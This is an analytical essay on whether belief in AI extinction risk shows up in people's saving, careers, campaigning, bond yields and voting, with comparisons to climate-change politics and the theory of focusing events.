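Saving and betting are ways of preparing for extinction, while campaigning is a way of preventing it. Whether preparation makes sense depends on the probability $p$. Whether campaigning makes sense depends mostly on something else, the amount $\Delta$ by which a person's effort lowers that probability. If avoiding extinction is worth $V$ to her, the effort is worthwhile when

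$$\Delta \times V > \text{cost of the effort}.$$

This formula does not include the size of the danger, which matters only as a limit on how much anyone can lower it. Suppose a year of full-time campaigning lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion. If Maria cares only about herself and values the rest of her life at \$10 million, that reduction is worth one cent to her. She should not campaign, whether she thinks the danger is 10% or 90%.

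The answer changes if she cares about everyone. With about 8 billion people alive, a one-in-a-billion reduction saves eight lives on average, which many people would consider a worthwhile result for a year's work. Low personal influence therefore fully excuses a selfish believer for not acting but only partly excuses an altruist, who also has to consider how uncertain $\Delta$ is and whether the same year of work would save more lives elsewhere.

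A whole population can also believe in a risk without acting on it. A million campaigners might halve the risk and make everyone better off, yet each of them can correctly think that staying at home makes almost no difference. Fiske gave a similar explanation for most Americans' calm about nuclear war.

In *You will be OK*, Boaz Barak, who works on AI alignment at an AI company, advises that if the chance of doom is X and a person can't change it, they should concentrate on the remaining 1-X, as Americans and Russians did during the Cold War. A commenter replied that people take precautions against dangers far less likely than 50%, for example by wearing seat belts. Barak agreed, since seat belts are a precaution that individuals control. Both treat the ability to affect the outcome as more important than its probability.

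Plans made for a surviving world can also look normal because the danger often doesn't change which option is better. Suppose Maria's daughter is choosing between training as a nurse and as an accountant, and both courses take three years. A 30% chance of extinction before she retires reduces the value of both careers by about the same amount. If nursing was the better choice without the danger, it still is. The danger mainly affects choices between enjoying something now and having more later.

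Campaigners have another reason to live fairly normally. Mowshowitz warns that people who exhaust themselves with work and dread don't help, and that it is better to stay healthy and solvent in case they can make a difference later. Someone who works 80 hours a week and burns out after two years does less than someone who works 40 hours a week for five. He also thinks that people who give up on a normal future find it harder to relate to others and to admit a mistake. Jeff Kaufman, in *AI Tweets* (2026), thinks most people should expect only one to three more years in which they can contribute productively, but should not live in a way that leaves them destitute if that period lasts longer.

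### Where the argument still has force

Inaction can be evidence of disbelief without proving it. How strong the evidence is depends on how much more common inaction is among people who don't believe:

$$\text{odds of belief after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{inaction} \mid \text{belief})}{P(\text{inaction} \mid \text{no belief})}.$$

We should expect nearly everyone to have an ordinary pension, whether they give extinction a 10% chance or no chance, so having one is almost no evidence of which view they hold. But suppose someone claims to be 90% sure of extinction within ten years, and that 30% of people who sincerely hold this view would still save normally for a pension, compared with 90% of those who claim it insincerely. If we were initially 80% confident that the person was sincere, learning that they save normally should reduce our confidence to about 57%. These numbers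 are invented, but they illustrate why the argument from inaction is much stronger against people who claim both a high probability and an early date.

Mowshowitz thinks it is fair to check whether people who say the world is definitely about to end are acting on that belief, but he considers it a "gotcha" to demand the same of people who say it might. He also admits that people who worry about AI rarely react in proportion to their beliefs, and that many keep the information separate from the rest of their thinking. He thinks some of them really are inconsistent, and that many of these may be better off than those who overreact.

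Telling a pollster that AI is a top-two issue doesn't require money, influence or giving up a pension. Yet roughly nine in ten voters who called extinction likely in The Argument's poll left AI off their lists. The replies about saving, betting and campaigning don't explain this. That leaves competition from other issues, or a weak belief.

Writing to a member of Congress also takes little effort, although one letter changes very little. A fair test would look at what the same person does about other causes. If someone never writes to politicians, their not writing about AI is not evidence about what they believe. But if someone writes about airport noise and local parking, where one letter also has little effect, low influence doesn't explain why they have never written about a danger they say will probably kill their children.

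The argument also counts against people whose own work adds to the risk they describe. Mowshowitz calls working directly on AI capabilities "maximally bad" and warns that people who join the field to make it safer usually end up doing capabilities work. A commenter on Barak's essay accused him of earning millions from what could be humanity's biggest mistake, but conceded that Barak's job on an alignment team complicated the charge. Claiming to have little influence is a weak defence for someone who builds the most advanced systems, because employers pay such people to influence the result.

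An engineer who helps build AI may sincerely believe that it has a 10% chance of causing extinction. She may also believe that a less careful company would build it if hers did not, or that the benefits justify the risk. If so, critics who infer from her inaction that she is insincere are mistaken, and they should instead ask what entitles her to take that risk with other people's lives.

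## Do careers, savings and markets show signs of the belief?

Some people who expect AI to end humanity have changed how they live. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025), an article in The Atlantic, reports that Nate Soares does not save for retirement. Soares told Wong that "we've run out of time" to put adequate technical safeguards in place, and that he now focuses more on raising awareness than on research.

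A second example comes from a forum post, *No-one in my org puts money in their pension* (Tobes, 2024). Tobes recalls meeting an AI alignment researcher at a London party in 2022 who said that nobody at his workplace took more than the minimum possible pension, because they all doubted they would need it. The example is weaker than the title suggests, because the organisation was the researcher's rather than Tobes's and its staff may have had small pensions. Tobes also warns that the post's stories rely on a "so so" memory.

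Readers of the post disagreed about whether to save for retirement. One regretted any money he had put into his Australian pension, while several others were still paying into theirs. One of them pointed out that money in an American retirement account is better protected from bankruptcy than ordinary savings. Another suggested that people who work on reducing catastrophic risks could treat their pension as a performance bonus, since they will collect it only if the world survives.

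These are anecdotes about a few unusual people. Tobes came close to collecting better evidence at an event on AI governance in June 2023, where people marked their views on a wall chart as they arrived. The largest cluster was around a 25% chance of catastrophe in about 20 years, and the second largest was around a 75% chance in about 7 years. Asking about pension contributions as well would have shown whether people in the second cluster saved less. The survey would also need to ask why they saved less, because someone who expects AI to make everyone rich has little reason to save either.

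Research on other dangers shows that people can act on a belief that they will die early. The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish collected several examples in an essay first posted in January 2023. In Malawi, a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy and led people to save more and spend more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which reduces life expectancy to around 60, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. A few studies found that Americans who saw a higher risk of nuclear war saved less. However, Chow and colleagues think studies of such disasters are severely limited as evidence about extinction.

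A Huntington's carrier has a test result about her own body, whereas a voter who says extinction is likely has usually only heard other people argue about it. If the voter's plans for college or retirement don't change at all, the voter may hold the belief weakly, or may think the probability is modest, which would justify only a small change in saving.

### Working on safety, staying and resigning

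Career choices are probably better evidence of the belief than pensions, because a worried person who changes jobs might reduce the danger instead of just preparing for it. Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 1,100 full-time equivalents worked on AI safety, roughly 600 of them on technical problems. AI Impacts found addresses for nearly 20,000 people who had published at six venues in one year. The technical safety workforce was equal to about 3% of that group, which is only part of the field.

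This looks small next to the 72% of researchers who want society to give AI safety research more priority. But the number of people in safety jobs depends on how many jobs employers and charities fund, as well as how many people want one. Applications per job would be a better measure of willingness. Belief in the danger can also lead people away from research. Tobes describes a PhD student in machine learning who thought AI would kill him. A year later he had left his course and felt much better, though he still thought AI would kill him.

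The most puzzling cases are people who describe a serious risk and keep working for the companies that create it. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has put the risk at more than 10% within a decade. His job is to make AI safer, so staying is at least consistent with what he says. Jacob Coxon, another Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026, warning that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his shares vested. Giving up money this way is much better evidence of belief than a survey answer.

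Worried employees who stay at AI companies often say that somebody else would take their job. If so, resigning wouldn't slow the company down, but staying in a safety job wouldn't protect anyone either, because the replacement would do the same safety work. The argument justifies staying only if a replacement would add about as much to the danger but do less to reduce it. This may be true of a specialist on a safety team that struggles to hire. It is much less believable of a leading engineer whose main work is making models more capable.

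Another common reason is influence. Safety researchers inside a company can study its best models before release and urge managers to be cautious. But outsiders can't see how often they succeed, and a large salary gives employees a motive to overestimate their influence. Respected safety researchers may also make a company look more careful than it is. An employee could answer part of this criticism by saying in advance what would make them leave, such as the release of a model that had failed a particular test.

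Some employees also think it is better for a careful company to lead than a careless one. But staff at several rival companies can believe their own employer is the most careful, and at most one group can be right. Each company's progress also gives the others a reason to hurry.

This may be why some employees prefer joint action to resigning. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" when it launched in July 2026. McAleese had counted about as many people in the whole safety field, many of them outside the companies, so many of the signatories probably had other kinds of jobs. Someone who thinks that one company slowing down alone would achieve nothing can consistently sign such a letter and keep their job. However, signing is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, and it doesn't show how likely the signatory thinks extinction is.

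### The interest-rate test

Investors have more money at stake than survey respondents, and their beliefs may show up in prices. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, propose looking at real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. People who expect to die soon have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be much richer. In either case lenders become scarcer and borrowers have to offer them more. The essay version summarises this with a standard rule:

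$$r = \rho + \sigma g$$

Here $r$ is the real interest rate, $\rho$ is the rate at which people discount the future, partly because they might die, $g$ is the growth rate of the economy, and $\sigma$ measures how much people want to keep their spending steady over time. With $\sigma$ at 1 and $\rho$ at 1%, growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%. If everyone were sure AI would raise growth to 30%, the rate would be 31%.

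The effect of extinction follows from the price of a bond. Suppose a bond pays \$1 in $T$ years, and investors think there is a chance $p$ that nobody will be alive to receive it. They will pay only $(1-p)$ times what they would otherwise have paid. The extra annual return $x$ that this lower price gives them satisfies

$$e^{-(r+x)T} = (1-p)\,e^{-rT}, \quad\text{so}\quad x = \frac{-\ln(1-p)}{T}.$$

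| Chance of extinction | Added to the yearly rate if over 10 years | Added to the yearly rate if over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 points | 0.35 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 23 points | 7.7 points |

Chow and colleagues included both extinction and faster growth in one model. They used a forecast for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, in which its yearly chance of arriving starts at 2% and later rises to 4%. They assumed a 15% chance that this AI would kill everyone and an 85% chance that it would raise growth to 30% a year. Over 30 years, these figures imply about a 63% chance of transformative AI and a 9% chance of extinction. The model's 30-year real interest rate was 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if transformative AI was impossible.

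Changing the chance that transformative AI kills everyone from 0% to 100% raised the model's interest rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. The difference is small because an extra dollar in 2053 is worth almost nothing to someone who is extremely rich by then, and nothing to someone who is dead. A very high interest rate therefore could not be used to tell whether investors expected great wealth or extinction, but a low rate is evidence that they expect neither.

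At the end of 2022, the 30-year real rate in the United States was 1.6%, and Chow and colleagues concluded that investors gave very little chance to transformative AI within ten years. If investors were wrong, anyone who knew better could profit by betting that rates would rise. Their essay mentions one AI safety researcher, Paul Christiano, who had publicly said he was making or had made such a bet.

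Rates have since risen. Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026) reports that an August auction of Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), US government bonds whose payments rise with inflation, produced the highest real yield for a bond of this length since 2001. If fear of extinction had caused the whole increase of about 1.4 percentage points since 2022, the formula would imply that investors now see a 34% chance of extinction within 30 years.

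The rise in yields also has more ordinary explanations than AI. Tipswatch attributes the rise during 2026 mostly to an inflation shock, and Econbrowser's *Real yields surging* (2026) reports that the 30-year real yield has risen 0.55 points since the US-Iran war began. In *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, a Barclays strategist also mentions strong economic growth and that central banks have stopped buying bonds. Someone who followed Chow and colleagues' advice and bet on higher rates may have made money without being right about AI.

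### Bond yields when companies release new models

The general level of interest rates has too many causes to show clearly what investors think about AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) instead examines how US bond yields change when AI news arrives. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If faster progress makes extinction or explosive growth more likely, yields should rise around these dates.

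Yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and were still lower six weeks after the release. To check whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew random sets of dates from the same years 5,000 times and measured the change around each set. The declines were larger than chance would normally produce in a window of 15 trading days on either side of the release, but in a window of 30 days they were no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing many bonds at once.

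On the forecasting site Metaculus, the predicted date for general AI moved closer around 17 of the releases and further away around the other 13. Yields fell significantly only around the 17, which appeared to bring good news about progress. This makes the fall harder to dismiss as a coincidence of timing, but the interest-rate test predicts a rise.

In a simple model of the economy, the average release would have to lower expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lower the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction, or such abundance that money no longer matters) by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the reductions in that chance would add up to almost 3 points, so investors would have had to start with a yearly chance of at least 3%, or about 60% over 30 years. That is hard to believe, because a chance that high would by itself have added about 3 points to the real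 interest rate, which was only 1.6% at the end of 2022. Andrews and Farboodi also call the model's assumptions implausible and consider other explanations.

They check whether extinction alone could explain the declines by comparing ordinary government bonds with inflation-protected ones that mature on the same day. Both would become worthless if humanity died out, so a change in the chance of extinction should move both prices by the same proportion and leave their ratio unchanged. The ratio did change for longer-dated bonds, so investors must have revised some other expectation as well, perhaps about inflation.

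Economists have offered several explanations in which good news about AI lowers yields:

- AI may enrich people who own shares while making workers, who hold more of their savings in safe assets, expect to be poorer. The workers then save more. Caleb Maresca proposed this in 2026, although Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, had described a model in which expectations about AI raise rates sharply.
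- Gains from AI may go mainly to wealthy households, which save a larger share of their money and so increase the demand for bonds.
- Faster growth would bring in more tax and make US government debt safer, as Kung, Lustig and Paron argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. But the price of insurance against a US default mostly didn't move around the releases, which counts against this explanation.

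*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) reports that yields fell around the release of closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, but rose around the release of open ones, which anyone can download. A theory that all AI progress affects interest rates in the same way can't explain this.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), a Marginal Revolution blog post on the first version of Andrews and Farboodi's study, answered the question in its title with "No". Andrews and Farboodi themselves conclude that investors do take the possibility seriously. Their evidence supports the modest claim that investors think AI matters for the whole economy, but it is not evidence that investors fear extinction, because more fear should have pushed yields up.

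Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, reach a compatible result. They study the natural rate of interest, the real rate that would remain once temporary shocks had passed, which has risen by about one percentage point in the United States since 2020. They find that it fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points in the three-day windows around AI releases, so AI news of this kind doesn't explain the rise. This confirmation isn't fully independent, because they follow the earlier studies in using release dates as AI news.

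### Could a market price extinction at all?

In a comment on Chow and colleagues' essay, one reader argued that bond prices can't reflect a probability of transformative AI because most traders don't have one in mind. Such traders would resemble survey respondents with nonattitudes, who answer questions on which they have no real opinion. Others replied that when traders ignore an important probability, someone has a financial reason to estimate it.

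That reply works less well for extinction, because bets on higher rates and Cowen's puts both pay off only if other investors become frightened in time. Employers may also not let traders wait that long. Another commenter noted that the trading firm Jane Street doesn't make interest-rate bets that could take years to pay off, so an employee who wanted to make one would have to leave and raise hundreds of millions of dollars elsewhere. A fund manager also risks losing her job if she bets on catastrophe and nothing happens for five years.

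The commenters also argued about how quickly investors had noticed COVID-19. One recalled that her household was discussing supplies on 6 February 2020, two weeks before US shares began to crash. Another replied that the crash began when a sensible investor would have become alarmed, just as several countries outside China were reporting sustained spread. If the second commenter is right, markets can respond quickly to an unfamiliar danger once there are cases to count, but an AI catastrophe might not produce countable cases in advance.

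Fear of a smaller disaster can also hide the effect of extinction fears on interest rates. People who expect to survive a catastrophe but lose their income have a reason to save more, which lowers rates. If investors worry about both outcomes, the two effects partly cancel out.

Even a common and sincere belief in extinction could have too small an effect on interest rates to detect. Chow and colleagues suggest treating asset prices as roughly an average of investors' expectations, weighted by wealth. Suppose that people who see a 50% chance of extinction within 30 years own a quarter of all wealth, and everyone else sees no chance. The weighted average is 12.5%, which would add about 0.45 percentage points to the 30-year interest rate. In 2022 alone, that rate rose by about 2 percentage points, probably because of inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy.

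The bond market is better evidence against stronger beliefs. If the owners of most wealth saw a 50% chance of extinction within ten years and changed their saving to match, ten-year real interest rates would be about 7 percentage points higher. In the data that Chow and colleagues used, real rates never exceeded 5%. But an investor who tells a pollster the chance is 50% and still pays into her pension as usual has the same effect on interest rates as one who has never heard of the danger.

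## How well does climate change serve as a model?

For decades, many people have told pollsters that they fear climate change and then voted on other issues. In October 2026, Gallup asked 1,057 registered voters how much each of 11 issues mattered to their vote in the midterm elections. According to UA.News' *Gallup names top concerns of US voters ahead of elections*, half called the economy extremely important and half said the same of healthcare. Only 29% said it of climate change, the lowest share for any issue. The Dallas Express reported that climate change also came last in Gallup's 2022 midterm poll, at 26%. Gallup found it near the bottom in 2018.

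Concern about climate change in the United States is still close to its highest recorded level, according to Global Government Forum's *Climate change concern among US citizens at near-record high* (2026). Even a single survey can show both concern and low priority. In *Climate Change in the American Mind*, Leiserowitz, Kotcher and colleagues report that 35% of registered voters in November 2025 called global warming very important to their vote, but only 1% named it as their most important issue, which put it 17th of 25.

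Polls may record some concern about climate change as concern about other issues. In a poll of 1,167 likely voters described in Grist's *Most voters believe climate change threatens the American Dream*, 58% expected climate change to make the American Dream harder to achieve or keep over the next 20 years. Only 2% named climate change as the greatest threat today, while more than half chose the cost of living. But more than half were also very worried that climate change would make life more expensive, so some people who chose the cost of living may have had climate change partly in mind.

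Americans have had decades to form an opinion about climate change. About seven in ten think global warming is happening and about six in ten think humans are the main cause, according to the National Center for Science Education's summary *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026). Answers made up on the spot are therefore a poor explanation for most of the gap between concern about climate change and the priority people give it. Millions of people can evidently believe in a serious danger and still give it low priority. This makes it more plausible that people do the same with AI, but doesn't confirm it, because far fewer people have had a settled view about AI for long.

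Climate change also shows that voters can see a clear difference between the parties on an issue and still rank it low. The Environmental Voter Project's *Midterm Battleground State Poll* (2026) found that 46% of likely voters in eight battleground states preferred the Democrats on climate change and pollution, while 21% preferred the Republicans. This was the Democrats' largest advantage on any issue, yet only 23% of Democrats put climate change among their top three priorities. Most voters in the NBC poll saw no clear difference between the parties on AI. If the parties took opposing positions, AI could start to affect votes without becoming a leading issue.

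### From attitudes to actions

In 1995, Stephen Kraus combined 88 studies of how well attitudes predict behaviour and found an average correlation of 0.38, so attitudes accounted for roughly 14% (0.38 squared) of the differences in behaviour. Intentions predict behaviour better, but changing them has a limited effect. In 2006, Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran combined 47 experiments and found that raising people's intentions by 0.66 standard deviations changed their behaviour by only 0.36.

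Attitudes predict behaviour much better when the question is about that specific behaviour. In 1979, Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard reported a study in which they asked women about birth control and checked two years later whether they had used the pill. A woman can approve of birth control and still have good reasons to avoid the pill, and attitudes towards birth control in general had a correlation of only 0.08 with pill use. The correlation was 0.32 for attitudes towards the pill and 0.57 for attitudes towards using it in the next two years.

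General concern about AI ending humanity may not predict a specific action, such as voting for a particular Senate candidate. A worried voter might distrust the candidate who promises stricter rules or think the rules would not work. A pollster would predict votes better by asking, "Would you vote against your party's candidate this November if she opposed safety tests for AI?"

General attitudes predict a whole pattern of behaviour better than they predict a single act. Russell Weigel and Lee Newman offered people a series of chances to help the environment, such as signing petitions and recycling. Environmental attitudes had a correlation of 0.62 with a combined score of these actions, and a much weaker one with a typical single act. A researcher studying worry about AI would therefore learn more from a combined score for reading about the danger, discussing it, donating, signing petitions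 and writing to politicians than from any one of these.

In German and Swiss surveys, Andreas Diekmann and Peter Preisendörfer found that environmental concern predicted easy actions, such as recycling, better than demanding ones, such as giving up a car. Webb and Sheeran found that intentions had less influence on actions that could become habits, so a commuter may sincerely decide to drive less and still drive to work every morning. Few habits are relevant to AI extinction in the way driving is relevant to climate change, but voting for the same party at every election may be one.

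### What people think others would do

People may also hold back because they expect too few others to join them. Peter Andre and colleagues asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming (Carbon Brief, 2024). Worldwide, 69% said yes, but respondents guessed on average that only 43 out of 100 people in their country would. The average guess was too low in all 125 countries.

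People who expected more support from others were also more willing to pay. Each additional percentage point in someone's guess went with a 0.46-point higher chance of being willing. If the guess caused the willingness, correcting the whole misjudgement would raise willingness by about

$$0.46 \times (69-43) \approx 12 \text{ points}.$$

However, being willing may itself lead people to give higher guesses, because they assume others are like them (the false consensus effect). The real effect of correcting the misjudgement is probably smaller than 12 points.

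Careless guessing can't explain why people underestimated how many others would pay. Random guesses between 0 and 100 average 50, so removing them would push the average guess below 43%, even further from the 69% who said they would pay. A more serious problem is that people may have exaggerated their own willingness, since saying yes sounded generous and didn't commit them to paying. If only 45% would really pay, the average guess was nearly right. In a US sample, people who said yes gave 43% more to a climate charity than people who said no. This is good evidence that the answers are related to people's willingness to give, but it doesn't show that 69% of people worldwide would actually pay every month.

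There seems to be no comparable survey about AI extinction. Most voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll expected AI to matter more in politics, so they don't seem to think everyone else is indifferent to it. But the poll doesn't show how many people they think fear extinction. A pollster could ask respondents whether they are concerned about AI ending humanity, and then how many out of 100 other people they think are concerned. If 46% were concerned but the average guess was 20%, many worried people might be keeping quiet because they thought they were unusual. Telling them the actual figure could make them more willing to speak, but it would not make AI more urgent to them than paying rent.

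### How climate change became a political issue

In several countries, organisations turned concern about climate change into specific demands. In Britain, Friends of the Earth campaigned for a law committing the government to cut emissions, and the Conservative opposition supported the idea. Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008 with only a handful of votes against. Cross-party support later weakened, and in 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Act.

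Germany already had a party that could benefit when concern about climate change rose. The Greens first entered the national parliament in 1983. Greta Thunberg began her school strike outside the Swedish parliament in August 2018, and after months of similar strikes in Germany, the Greens won 20.5% of the German vote in the 2019 European Parliament election, nearly double their previous share. The government agreed a package of climate measures that September, on the day of a global strike. The strikes probably helped, although they followed an unusually hot summer, and disasters and extreme weather can raise concern on their own. By the 2024 European election, the Greens' share had fallen back to 11.9%.

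In the United States, young activists from the Sunrise Movement occupied the office of Nancy Pelosi, the leading Democrat in the House of Representatives, in November 2018 to demand a "Green New Deal". Climate policy then became more prominent among Democrats, and in August 2022 Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, the country's largest climate law, with no Republican votes. Two months later, climate change ranked last among the issues in Gallup's midterm poll. An issue can rank low with voters and still lead to major legislation if one party's politicians and activists care enough and the party has the votes. Relying on one party made the law vulnerable, and in 2025 a Republican Congress cut back many of its clean-energy tax credits.

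The growing party divide made climate change a higher priority among Democrats and kept it a low one among Republicans. EnviroNews Nigeria's *Global warming a vital issue in voting decisions* (2026) reproduces George Mason University figures on the share of voters who call global warming very important to their vote. Since 2014, that share has risen 9 to 12 points among groups of Democrats, fallen 3 to 4 points among groups of Republicans, and risen only 3 points overall.

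The Pew Research Center (2026) found that 66% of voters who supported Democratic candidates in the 2026 midterms called environment and climate policy very important to their vote, compared with 15% of those who supported Republicans. The overall figure was 41%. If we ignore undecided voters, these results imply that about 51% of the sample supported Democrats. Suppose every one of them came to see climate change as very important, while Republicans did not change:

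$$0.51 \times 100\% + 0.49 \times 15\% \approx 58\%.$$

That would still be below healthcare, which 68% of all voters called very important.

Candidates apparently see little to gain from talking about climate change. According to Mother Jones' *Midterm voters are worried about climate, but their candidates are ignoring it* (2026), only two of the major-party Senate candidates in eight battleground states mentioned "climate" on their campaign websites. One of them, Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan, told Fox News that he would not defend the Green New Deal. The Environmental Voter Project, an advocacy group, thinks candidates are making a mistake by staying silent, because 59% of voters in its poll wanted politicians to talk more about climate change and pollution, while 17% wanted less. But voters can want more discussion and still choose a candidate for other reasons. The silence may also keep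 voters from thinking about the issue, which would give the next candidate a reason to avoid it.

The pattern extends beyond the United States. Planet Detroit (2025) reports that in 2024 candidates rarely talked about climate change in much of Europe and Latin America, or in India and Indonesia, although people there recognised it as a major problem. Mexico elected a climate scientist, Claudia Sheinbaum, as president that year, but that doesn't show that people voted for her because of climate change.

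### Is fear of AI becoming partisan?

In 2023, liberals and conservatives were about equally concerned that AI would end humanity, but liberals have since become more concerned. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals by September 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. YouGov's earlier polls found no increase among the public as a whole up to June 2025, so much of the rise among liberals may be recent.

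A steady national average can hide this kind of change. In Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026), 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, the same share as in 2023, but that share had risen from 46% to 56% among Democrats and fallen from 59% to 49% among Republicans. Liberal Democrats (up 18 points) and conservative Republicans (down 14) accounted for most of the change.

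The size of the partisan divide depends on the question. In September 2026, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). A Politico poll that month found a smaller difference on extinction, as Smith reports in the conservative outlet Blaze News. When respondents were grouped by their 2024 vote, 17% on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, and 72% on the left and 61% on the right saw at least a moderate risk.

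Democratic and Republican supporters differ much less over AI's importance to their vote than over climate change's. Pew found that 54% of Democratic supporters and 34% of Republican supporters called AI very important to their vote, a gap of 20 points compared with 51 for climate change. Even the 20 points may exaggerate the division over AI, because Democrats called most issues more important than Republicans did. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports the same tendency in Gallup's polling. Across all 16 issues on Pew's list, the share calling an issue very important averaged about 13 points higher among Democratic supporters. AI's gap exceeds that average by only about 7 points, and climate change's exceeds it by 38.

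Liberals may have become more afraid of AI because of what they read about it, or because they associate AI companies with politicians they dislike. Some of their answers may express political loyalty rather than fear. Because few voters consider AI a leading issue, cues from politicians could also widen the divide. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on developing artificial superintelligence, and President Trump rejected the idea because he wanted America to lead the AI race.

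So far, the parties have not divided neatly over AI. According to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, headlined the same forum on AI that month. About 60% of voters supported limits on new data centres, regardless of party.

### Comparing the two dangers

The table compares the two issues on the points most likely to affect whether concern leads to action.

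| | Climate change | Extinction caused by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Visible harm so far | Heatwaves, floods and higher household bills | Smaller AI harms, but nothing close to extinction |
| What one person can do | Use less energy, pay, vote or campaign | Mostly vote, campaign or work on safety |
| Expert agreement | Nearly all climate scientists agree that humans are causing warming | A quarter of AI researchers say 1% or less, and a quarter say 25% or more |
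| Time scale | Gradual, over decades | Disputed, and possibly sudden |
| Organised opponents | Mainly fossil-fuel companies and their political allies | Some AI companies and investors, though several company heads warn of the danger themselves |
| Party gap in voting priority (Pew) | 51 points | 20 points |

Visible harm probably makes people more willing to act, but it has not been enough to make climate change a leading issue. In Andre and colleagues' survey, an average of 77% of people in the hottest fifth of countries were willing to give 1% of their income, compared with 64% in the coldest fifth. The relationship remained after the researchers accounted for income, which tends to be lower in hot countries. In the United States, Grist cites an estimate that global warming already costs families \$400 to \$900 a year. Voters still rank climate change low, so visible harm from AI would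 not necessarily make it a priority.

The research on personal habits transfers poorly to AI. Giving up flying reduces emissions slightly, but a person who stops using a chatbot does almost nothing to prevent extinction. Most Americans (55%) disagree that one person's actions make no difference to global warming. The belief that one person can make a difference would be harder to justify for AI, except for people who work on it or make policy. Worried voters therefore depend more on organisations that can combine their efforts. The climate campaigns are most useful as a model here because they gave supporters a particular law or policy to demand.

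AI campaigners also can't copy the climate message that experts agree. Climate scientists are nearly unanimous that the planet is already warming, and even so, about one in five Americans believes that they disagree a lot about it. AI researchers are making a forecast, and they disagree about the risk of extinction. Campaigners could accurately say, however, that about half of the researchers surveyed gave catastrophe at least a 10% chance.

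AI safety campaigners can cite warnings from the heads of AI companies, who have a financial reason to play down the danger. Oil companies gave climate campaigners no comparable help. Engagious (2026), a firm that tests political messages, found that warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. It also found that people supported six proposed AI policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that holds up outside a message test, campaigners may be able to win conservatives' support for safety rules without first persuading them that extinction is likely.

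The most important difference between climate change and AI may be how much time campaigners have. Germany's Greens had been in parliament for 36 years when the government agreed its 2019 climate package, and climate campaigners elsewhere have been able to try again after losing an election or seeing a law weakened. AI's critics may not get many chances to try again if AI could cause a catastrophe within ten years, but they have more time to build support in both American parties, which climate campaigners have not yet done, if the danger is further off or much smaller than they fear.

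## Which events have turned quiet concern into political action?

Climate campaigners have worked for decades to turn concern into law, but some other concerns have led to laws much faster. In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Less than four months later, the German parliament voted to close every nuclear plant in Germany, where there had been no such accident. Fukushima was a focusing event, a sudden, visible harm or scare that draws public and official attention to a problem. Many other disasters have drawn as much attention but changed little.

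### Three theories of sudden attention

The political scientist John Kingdon introduced the term "focusing event" in 1984. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) summarises his theory, which describes three separate "streams" in politics. The first is problems that people want the government to deal with, the second is worked-out proposals, and the third is elections, interest groups and the public mood. An issue reaches the government's agenda when the three meet in a brief "policy window", often because an advocate with a proposal ready presents it as the answer to the latest crisis. Because an issue can reach the agenda without becoming law, later researchers added a second window, in which party numbers and veto powers affect whether a proposal passes.

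Signé notes a dispute over whether Kingdon's theory makes testable predictions or only describes what happened. If researchers decide that a window was open because a law passed, no result can count against the theory. To test it, they would have to record the state of the three streams beforehand. The theory would be wrong if laws passed no more often when the streams lined up than when one was missing.

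For Kingdon, a focusing event could be a disaster, a powerful symbol or even a policymaker's personal experience. Birkland (2018) considers this too broad. His own definition, which DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) quote in *During Disaster*, has four parts:

- The event is sudden and relatively rare.
- It does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm.
- The harm is, or could be, concentrated in a particular place or community.
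- Policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time.

*Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) examines natural disasters and industrial accidents. Birkland calls such events "potential" focusing events because nobody can know in advance how much attention one will get. Most of those studied changed which issues dominated their policy field, and some led interest groups to mobilise, either to spread the issue or to contain it. A single event that draws little attention doesn't refute the theory, so a test needs many events. It would count against the theory if sudden disasters moved up the agenda no faster than slow ones, or if organised groups made no difference to what followed.

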